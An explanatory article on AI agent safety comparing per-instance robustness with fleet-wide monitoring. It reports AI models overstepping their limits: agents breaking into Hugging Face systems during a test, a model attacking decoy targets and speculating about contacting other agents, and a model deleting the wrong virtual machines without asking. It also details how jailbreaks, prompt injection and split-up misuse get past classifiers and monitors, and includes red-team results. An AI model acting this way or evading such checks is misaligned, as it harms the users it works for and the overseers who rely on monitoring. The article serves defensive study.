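# Fleet-wide monitoring and per-instance robustness in AI agent safety

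## Two places to defend a fleet of AI agents

Per-instance robustness and fleet-wide monitoring are two approaches to the safety of AI agents, the language models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent out to do work for customers. Per-instance robustness is the ability of one running copy of a model to resist attack, with help from any guards that judge only the current conversation. Fleet-wide monitoring is the central analysis of many sessions and accounts together to find patterns that no single session shows. Large providers do both. People disagree about how much each can be relied on, and therefore about where to focus effort and how much customer data a provider needs to keep.

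An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a web search or an edit to a file (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026). The program adds the tool's output to the conversation before the next step. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, handling one conversation or task. A *session* is that conversation or task from start to finish, and an *account* is the identity under which a customer opens sessions and pays for them. A provider's *fleet* is all the instances it runs, across all its customers.

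An account doesn't reliably identify one person. Someone can open several accounts, and a single business account may carry traffic from thousands of people who use that business's app. Anthropic lets these business customers choose whether to send a scrambled identifier for each end user.

### Why copies share their weaknesses

Every instance of a model runs on the same weights, the numbers that training produced. Instances differ only in the developer's instructions, the available tools, the text so far, and the randomness in how the model picks its words. An attack that exploits the weights therefore tends to work on many instances.

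Computer security researchers have long called this problem monoculture. One exploit can bring down a whole network of machines that run identical software. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure this vulnerability for AI models in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They find the smallest set of distinct attacks that breaks a chosen share of a pool of models, then divide the size of that set by the number of models in the pool. If the pool contains M exact copies and randomness is removed, any attack that breaks one copy breaks all of them, so the measure falls to its minimum, 1/M.

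Their experiments concern pools of *different* models, where the result is less obvious. In one, 20 digit-recognition models of varied design learned from the labels of a single teacher model. Afterwards, far fewer distinct attacks were enough to break 85% of the pool, but the success rate against individual models hardly changed, so testing one model at a time would have missed the effect. The team also estimates that pools of models that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus 4.6 have lower systemic robustness than the corresponding parent pools. A weakness may therefore extend beyond one provider's fleet to models that the provider cannot monitor.

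The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when one model underlies applications in healthcare, finance and education, a single vulnerability can cause failures in all of them at once. Redundancy helps little if the redundant agents are identical. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents on the same base model can all fail on one adversarial prompt, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. Uniformity also helps the defender, because one corrected model or guard protects every copy once it has reached every server.

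### Three threats

Misuse starts with a user who wants help with something like a cyberattack or a weapon. When the model refuses, the user tries a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, which makes it worth sharing and reusing. A careful user may avoid asking for anything objectionable through *distributed misuse*, which means splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts across sessions or accounts. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, includes permissible steps that add up to a harmful workflow "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". Brown, Bhargav and colleagues argue in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) that ordinary monitors miss misuse visible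 only in aggregate because they score one agent's context at a time.

In *prompt injection*, a third party hijacks an agent working for someone else by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file. The account holder has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. (OpenAI also uses the term for "direct" attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, but those belong with jailbreaks because they come from the user.) A defence that works against misuse may fail against injection. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Each score is the probability that a monitor ranks a random attack above a random harmless transcript, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split-up misuse and 0.99 on injection, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injection.

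A model can also misbehave with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a separate route to severe harm, after an incident in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a simulated version of that test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs. Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Instances may also look for one another. In a sample of Sol's runs on the same kind of task, 43% contained speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra.

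These differences determine which responses will help after an alarm. Banning the account stops a misuser, at least until they open another. After a prompt injection, a ban punishes the victim and leaves the poisoned web page in place. If the model itself is at fault, there is no misuser to ban. Stolen passwords make these cases harder to tell apart. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse that used the credentials of legitimate companies.

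The two laboratories' positions are compatible, and some of their difference in emphasis also comes from the threats they address. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats alignment, which means training a model to pursue the right goals, as the main defence against misbehaviour by the model itself, with monitoring as an additional layer. Anthropic, writing mainly about misuse, holds that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough.

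### Four layers of defence

Anthropic and OpenAI use similar layers of defence. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes training, real-time classifiers, action against accounts, and monitoring that goes beyond single prompts and accounts. OpenAI's documents for Astra describe close equivalents.

| Layer | Evidence available | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
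| The model's training | The current conversation, including tool results | As the model writes a reply or chooses an action | Refuse, give a safe partial answer, ignore planted instructions |
| Request-level guard | One exchange, with its conversation; in some designs also the model's reasoning or internal activity | In real time, or slightly behind the agent | Block a reply, pause or end the session |
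| Account-level enforcement | One account's record of flags and behaviour | Once the record crosses a risk threshold | Add monitoring, tighten refusals, restrict, suspend or ban the account |
| Analysis across accounts | Traffic from many accounts over time, plus outside intelligence | Mostly after the event; some designs run live | Expose coordinated campaigns, trigger investigations and bans, supply examples for better guards |

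The top two rows cover per-instance robustness. The bottom two cover central functions that use data from more than one conversation, but only the last can find a pattern spread over several accounts.

A *request-level guard* is a classifier that allows or blocks one exchange without knowledge of other users' sessions. OpenAI's misuse guard for Astra has two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and sends those that do to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the reply using a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk ones. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can halt the reply partway through while a separate check runs. OpenAI has also added a monitor for misbehaviour by the model, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause the session. It runs alongside the agent,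 so harm can occur before it intervenes. Some requests reach OpenAI without a conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot link them into one task or pause that task.

Analysis across accounts can take more time and needs more data. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with its Fable 5 model so that it could correlate activity over time and between accounts. One way to do this is to group similar sessions.

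Guards that learn from traffic can involve both per-instance robustness and fleet-wide monitoring. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes real-time classifiers, which the company calls constitutional classifiers, that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Slower offline monitoring looks for jailbreaks in use, and engineers can then adjust the classifiers to stop them. Which layer a defence belongs to depends on the information available when the decision is made. A guard that judges one conversation is part of per-instance robustness, wherever its training examples came from, but collecting attacks from many customers' traffic and retraining the guard on them is a fleet-level process. The same rule applies to a feature of Astra that OpenAI describes, in which accounts assessed as higher risk get a version of the model's behaviour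 that refuses more. The assessment is made centrally, and the refusal then happens inside one instance. Both layers can therefore contribute to blocking an attack, and a test of the finished guard will not show how much each contributed.

### Counting attacks and alarms

Three rates recur in the evidence. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. *Recall* is the share of real attacks that a monitor catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions or requests that it flags.

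Measures of robustness and monitoring both depend on what is counted. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, counted one query at a time. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap between them has more than one cause, but repeated attempts alone raise the chance of success considerably. An attack with a 1% chance per try has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent tries, and a 63% chance in 100. A monitor's recall similarly depends on whether it is measured by session or by campaign. A monitor can miss most of the sessions in a campaign and still catch the campaign if one flag leads investigators to the rest.

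False positives matter so much because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a fleet handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

- True alarms: 90% of 100, or 90.
- False alarms: 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions, or about 10,000.
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 / (90 + 10,000), or about 0.9%.

Better recall barely helps. Even if the monitor caught all 100, only 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten would raise that share to about 8%. For half of all alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 111,000.

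Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). His hypothetical network produced a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only around 2% of alarms would be real, and he thought nobody would bother to respond to them.

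A flag rate near 0.1% is realistic for current systems. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper sibling of Astra, on 50,319 internal coding tasks, it got 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.083%. That figure mixes true and false alarms and does not cover misuse, but at 10 million sessions a day it would mean about 8,300 flags. Research benchmarks often allow far more. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would mean up to a million false alarms a day at that volume. High recall on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work across a fleet, unless its false positive rate carries over too.

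Ten thousand false alarms are tolerable if each one only sends the case to a second, slower model, but not if each one leads to a ban. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's two tiers. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones, 81 real and 100 false alarms remain, few enough for people to read. But this calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If the second model mistakes the same legitimate security work for an attack, most of the false alarms will remain.

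### What the two positions disagree about

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* examines how a laboratory could control misuse while its models remain open to jailbreaks. Whether it can depends first on how many requests a harm needs. Anthropic expects a weapon-builder without expertise to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which gives a monitor time, but it concedes that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. A larger number of requests helps the monitor only if the provider has *linkage*, the ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to one actor. A *stateful monitor* uses evidence from earlier requests to judge new ones, but its value depends on the span of interaction it can observe, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). Attacks can also do harm during the *exposure window*,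 the time from an attack's first use until the fix runs everywhere. *Rapid response*, the updating of a defence soon after a new attack appears, can shorten that window, but data stolen during it cannot be recalled. Layers of defence may also fail together. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes three strong models that all approve the same forged invoice, and counts them as one monitor. If a fleet-wide monitor and the instances it watches similarly miss the same attacks, the provider has less protection than their separate scores suggest.

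## The case for making each instance resist attack

Fleet-wide monitoring mostly works after an attack has succeeded. The provider notices a pattern, then uses a ban or a patch to protect against later attacks. People who prioritize per-instance robustness point first to harms that this process is too slow to prevent. An attacker who needs one missing piece of technical advice has it as soon as the model replies, and banning the account doesn't take it back.

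Agents leave even less time, because they act as well as answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an example with no attacker. A user inside the company allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a remote server. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so without asking it chose three others, killed the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and said that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI's monitor detected the episode, but a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can't restore lost files.

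### Prompt injection

The argument is strongest when a third party hijacks the agent. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page needs no account with the model's provider, so the provider has nobody to ban. The hijacked agent already has its owner's permissions and can forward files or spend money at its next step. A central monitor might detect that several customers' agents went wrong after visiting the same page, and the provider could then block it. But the early victims would already have lost their data. To protect them, the instance or a guard on its session has to resist the attack the first time it encounters it.

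Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that success rates for these attacks have declined over time, and OpenAI's published scores show large improvements. One OpenAI test hides known attacks in the output of connectors, which link an agent to outside services. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. Stronger attacks, aimed at web search and function calls, still succeed more often. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of those, Sol resisted 91.0%, and Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, resisted 94.6%.

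An agent with a perfect score against known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Sol did much worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, which gives an attacker repeated attempts, than it did on connectors.

Even a tiny failure rate matters across a fleet. Astra failed on 0.21% of queries in OpenAI's internal injection test. At that rate, a poisoned page read by 330 agents would have an even chance of hijacking at least one, if their failures were independent. Copies that share weights are likely to fail on the same attacks, however. A typical injection probably works on almost none of them, while an unusually good one works on many. An average over many attacks can therefore hide the one page that causes most of the damage.

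An instance can also limit the damage by checking with its user before a risky step. On OpenAI's test of whether a model handles such confirmations properly, Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages. OpenAI ran this test separately from the injection tests, so the scores don't show whether a hijacked agent would still check with its user.

### Monitors are models too

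A provider that relies on monitoring still needs robust models, because models do most of the monitoring. The alternative is to pay people to read everything. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 and sends 300 requests a month, and a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each request. The review would take 75 minutes and cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15, which is between about a third and nearly all of the subscription. Even at one cent per request, a service that handles three trillion requests a year would pay $30 billion. Agents would raise the cost further, since a single session can contain hundreds of tool calls.

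An automatic filter that discards 99% of traffic as safe would cut the cost of human review by 99%, but an attacker might be able to disguise a request so that the filter discards it and no reviewer sees it. If the filter has this weakness, the provider must either let some attacks through or pay people to review more traffic.

Current filters have such weaknesses. OpenAI tested the two-tier misuse monitor for GPT-5.6 on a deliberately difficult set of cases, and the monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The set was fixed, so an attacker who can keep adjusting a request until it passes should get through more often.

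### How a request-level guard works

Relying this heavily on robustness makes sense only if it can be built. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifiers should block and allow. For instance, the rules allow questions about the properties of household chemicals but block requests for help acquiring restricted ones.

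A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests and replies, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they have another model invent further attacks. They add a large pool of ordinary harmless text so that the guard learns to recognize normal use. They then train language models to distinguish allowed from forbidden content. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

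The 2025 design used two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the reply as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If that estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the reply off.

A guard like this has a privacy advantage mainly because it doesn't have to store what users say once it is running. It can score an exchange and then delete it, while a fleet-wide monitor has to keep evidence to compare sessions. Even the harmless training examples came from contractors, not from Anthropic's customers. However, the company did use customer data to check for false alarms, including a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service.

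### Thousands of hours of attempts

To test the guard, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model graded each answer against what an unguarded model would give. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's. One seemed at first to succeed, but only because a bug let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

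The prototype was far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Human attackers did not test this version in the study, so their 3,000 hours of attempts are evidence only about the strict prototype.

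In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a structural weakness in the older design. A request and a reply can each look harmless to a classifier that sees only one of them. Their *exchange classifier* therefore reads the two together. It was harder to beat but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive second stage, much as OpenAI's two-tier guard does.

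In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's own internal activity. At each token, the model's layers compute a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, and training sets w and b. A higher z_t means harm is more likely. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model the paper uses as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

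Two changes to the training made the probe good enough to use. Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single high score would not get a whole reply flagged. They also changed how errors were weighted, because each label covers a complete exchange. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one later becomes dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on that opening, because half the replies that begin that way are labelled "harmful". The researchers therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the averaged score. Training then concentrates on passages the probe scores as strongly harmful and gives the opening little weight.

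The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For those, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The pair works better than two separate classifiers, partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by having people attack each one. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

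| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute cost, relative to the oldest design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

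Participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions from the oldest design, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the final design in 1,736 hours.

The reduction in compute overhead is the most certain of these results. If the old pair added the 23.7% to compute that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new guard would add less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is little evidence of a difference between the two designs. At the oldest design's rate, the average would be 3.7, but attackers would still find one or none by chance about 12% of the time, assuming that attempts are independent.

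The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. At 10 million requests a day, 0.05% still means 5,000 refusals, most of them presumably of harmless requests.

A bounty programme can also miss attacks. Paid participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

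These tests also give limited support to the argument about harms that need only one answer, because they measure whether an attacker can get *every* answer. In the 2025 programme, attackers got an answer to the hardest question in only four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, counting answers with half the full detail. Sharma and colleagues illustrate why a universal jailbreak matters with their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, but for a harm with a single step it is still 60%. The published evidence for robustness is thus strongest for long projects, in which, as Redwood Research replies, a monitor gets many chances to catch the attacker.

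### How long the best systems hold out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a rougher measure, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the newer system took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

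Cybersecurity safeguards did no better in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found, in six hours of expert work, a jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

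OpenAI prepared more thoroughly for GPT-5.6, using over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the defences. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expects further testing would find similar attacks. Blocking the best attack a company has found is therefore poor evidence that no other attack exists.

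A criminal would probably need longer than these testers did. For GPT-5.6, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy and saw the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, none of which an ordinary customer can do. But the testers had limited time, while a determined group can keep trying for as long as it avoids being banned.

A jailbreak can make a model less capable, and some researchers have hoped this would add a further layer of protection. Cunningham and colleagues found this effect with Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. But the effect isn't dependable. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on a cybersecurity benchmark under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. The institute's jailbreaks also appeared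 to preserve Sol's abilities.

OpenAI has since made the model itself harder to jailbreak. It reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. An attacker who gets past those refusals must still evade the classifiers around the model.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it built a toolkit that automatically recombines the components of known jailbreaks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

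- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: no universal jailbreak found, with an estimated cost above $14,000 if one exists.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300.
- Grok 4.5: $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 for cybersecurity alone.

Sol's result is compatible with the institute's jailbreaks within hours because the two exercises measured different things. FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a jailbreak with its own toolkit and little expertise, and it deliberately held some attacks back. The institute's experts could invent attacks and had information about the defences. Resistance to low-effort attackers is worth having because most people who try a jailbreak aren't experts, but it doesn't carry over to expert attackers.

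### Uneven protection

The gap between $58 and $14,000 can support either side of the debate. It supports making each instance resist attack because it shows that robustness responds to investment. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, credits the recent gains to deliberate effort, such as separate classifiers and extra training. More capable models don't become robust by themselves. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, the institute found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

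But an attacker can choose the weakest provider. The institute's experts needed around 30 minutes to break one company's latest model and about five hours to break another's, according to Davies. If Claude refuses a user who can get the same help from Grok, Claude's robustness has prevented little. Fleet-wide monitoring at Anthropic wouldn't help either, because it doesn't cover other companies' servers. Neither robustness nor monitoring protects a model whose weights anyone can download, since the user can remove the refusals and switch off the safeguards.

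Protection also varies by topic within a single model. Davies reports that one model resisted attack for about five hours on a narrow set of biological requests, but for only about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. The institute also found cases where a model answered a malicious request without a jailbreak. Companies have focused most on biological weapons, where a safeguard can block a good deal without hurting many customers. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. This matters especially for agents because much of their work involves code and computer systems, so a safeguard can't refuse the whole subject.

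The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay when dangerous help becomes easy to get and widely available, giving society time to prepare. Raising the time needed to find a jailbreak from 10 minutes to seven hours also puts attacks beyond many casual users, but anyone who obtains the jailbreak afterwards may need only minutes to use it.

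## The case for watching the whole fleet

An attacker who needs a hundred answers has to get past the defences a hundred times, while a provider monitoring for attacks has to notice only one of those attempts. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, based a proposal on this asymmetry in 2024. They argued that the proposal could work even with models no more robust than Claude 2 and GPT-4, which people could already jailbreak.

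### Three premises

*Serious harm takes many requests.* Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagine a small team of would-be bioterrorists who aren't experts and keep getting stuck. A model gives them many hours of advice that a human expert would refuse to give. The proposal assumes this takes at least hundreds of requests, possibly thousands. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the proposal, isn't a biosecurity expert and leaves open whether the assumption is right.

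A refusal stops only one request, but a provider that knows who its customer is can permanently ban that person and refer them to the FBI after a single confirmed attempt. The monitor can therefore miss most of what an attacker sends and still catch the attacker.

*Bans stop attackers from practising.* An attacker who is banned after an early failure can't keep adjusting a request until it works, and so has to get nearly everything right without that feedback. For this to work, attackers shouldn't learn that the monitor has flagged them until the ban arrives. Real-time blocking weakens the effect because it shows attackers which wordings failed. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest blocking moderately suspicious requests as an option, but accept that this would give attackers some room to experiment.

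### The design for biology

The provider removes biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from its main model's training data and checks that the model has little knowledge of these fields. For customers who need help with biology, the provider trains a second version on the excluded material and offers it through a separate endpoint with its own rules.

Customers of that endpoint must prove their identity, for instance with a passport. This makes it harder to open a second account and lets prosecutors identify the customer. Access costs perhaps five times as much, which discourages unnecessary use and pays for the monitoring. The model also has ordinary refusal training, but the design doesn't depend on it.

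An *ensemble* of monitors, meaning several models that judge the same traffic, then looks for signs of bioterrorism. Each monitor is deliberately given a different input. One might read only the request and another only the reply, while others get a paraphrase or a version with parts missing. An attack that gets past one monitor should then be less likely to get past them all. The drawback is that a monitor with less information is worse at its ordinary job. This drawback may be substantial, since Cunningham and colleagues later found that a monitor was harder to beat when it read the request and the reply together.

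Biology experts audit the requests that the ensemble rates most suspicious, perhaps the top 1% or 0.1%. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the provider bans the customer and contacts the FBI. The provider also permanently bans customers who attempt a jailbreak. To test the design, the provider asks several red teams to make around 50 varied bioterrorism requests each. The design passes only if the monitors are very likely to catch them. The teams know the general design and can practise on a mock-up built from open models, as a real attacker could.

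OpenAI now sells something close to this endpoint. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), its specialized biology model has been available to eligible organizations worldwide since September, with separate pricing from October. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI reviews each applicant's purpose, governance and security before granting access. The model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI relies on vetting, later review and the power to revoke access rather than on automated monitors that block the model's replies in real time.

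A large part of the 2024 design is missing, though, because OpenAI built Rosalind by further training GPT-5.5, a general model that already had enough biological capability to require safeguards against severe harm. GPT-5.5 even did better than Rosalind on a test of virology troubleshooting. Someone who fails the vetting can still try GPT-5.5, so OpenAI needs robust safeguards on it, whereas Greenblatt and Shlegeris would have relied on the general model's lack of dangerous biological knowledge.

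### The design for cybercrime

Thousands of people already hack for a living. Redwood Research argues that unless a model is far better than they are, it adds to the damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. To keep losses below $100 million, a provider might then need to keep criminal requests below about 100,000, which implies $1,000 of damage per request. The provider could miss many criminal requests and still meet that target.

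A separate endpoint won't work for cybercrime, because the main model will probably be capable of it whatever the provider does. The monitoring has to cover the main product, so it has to be cheap. Weak models read everything, and stronger ones read a random sample plus whatever the weak ones flag. People audit perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 1,000 audits a day, compared with 100,000 if the provider audited 1%.

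Identity checks may be impractical for so many customers, and without them bans are easy to evade. But the provider can still estimate how many criminal requests pass through the whole fleet and guess at the damage. A guard that checks one conversation at a time could not produce that estimate. If the total crosses a threshold, the provider can start requiring identification.

The figure of $1,000 per request looks less safe now that agents carry out attacks themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks by criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. In one case, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which leaves very little time for a human audit. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its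 customers. An agent may make hundreds of requests during such an attack, but the damage could still exceed $1,000 per request.

### How weak can the monitor be?

Suppose that people audit the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to the biology endpoint, and that a competent attacker's request has only a 5% chance of being among them. If q is the chance of catching each request, n is the number of requests the attacker needs, and the requests are independent, then

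P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.05 and n = 100, the monitor catches the attacker with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. It catches half of all attackers by their 14th request. The result depends heavily on how many requests the harm needs:

| Requests needed | Chance of catching one attacker | Chance that at least one of 200 attackers finishes | Chance of catching one attacker if a tenth of attackers are undetectable |
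|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | nearly 100% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 70% | 89% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 0.7% | 90% |

For a harm that needs only five requests, the monitor would have to catch 64% of them, not 5%, to reach the same 99.4%.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris point out that even if each attacker needs 100 requests, one of 200 attackers would probably succeed. They propose a rule that the company must shut down the endpoint or make the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models. An earlier version required the company to make failure five times less likely. A small increase in q, from 5% to about 6.5%, would achieve that and cut the 70% in the table to 21%. If attackers arrive one after another and the investigations stay open, the rule takes effect at the fourth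 detection, when the chance that anyone has already succeeded is about 2%. If they all start in the same week, it may take effect too late.

The independence assumption is harder to defend, because an attacker who finds a disguise that the monitor doesn't recognize will use it for every request. If one attacker in ten has such a disguise, the chance of catching a random attacker falls from 99.4% to about 89%, and around 20 of the 200 attackers get through instead of one. Monitoring more requests barely helps, because the monitor can never catch more than 90% of attackers.

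A red-team score can hide this weakness. A measured catch rate of 5% might mean that each request from any attacker has a 5% chance of being caught. It might also mean that the monitor catches everything from one attacker in twenty and nothing from the rest, however many requests they send. A provider therefore needs to know how detection varies between attackers. The ensemble and the bans are supposed to keep undetectable attackers rare, but the 99.4% figure holds only if there are none.

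The calculation also leaves out time. If an attacker sends all 100 requests in an afternoon and the auditors read them the next morning, the ban comes too late. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing any user who has many requests waiting for an audit.

### Bans and police reports in practice

A ban may only slow an attacker down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could measure the delay. One red team attacks the safeguards and keeps its accounts, but the company adds time to the team's score whenever it would have banned an account. A second team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add.

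The results give E(r), the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards in order to get r harmful requests answered. If a novice with an unguarded model would make Q such requests a day, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds after a given amount of time. The attacker makes the same progress as before, only later. In Redwood's example, 100 requests with a 5% risk each would lead to five bans on average. If the attacker makes ten requests a day and needs a week to obtain each new identity, a ten-day project takes 45 days. The risk falls because some people will give up before then. Clymer and colleagues treat separate attempts as independent, an assumption that a widely shared jailbreak would break. They also accept that this kind of case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

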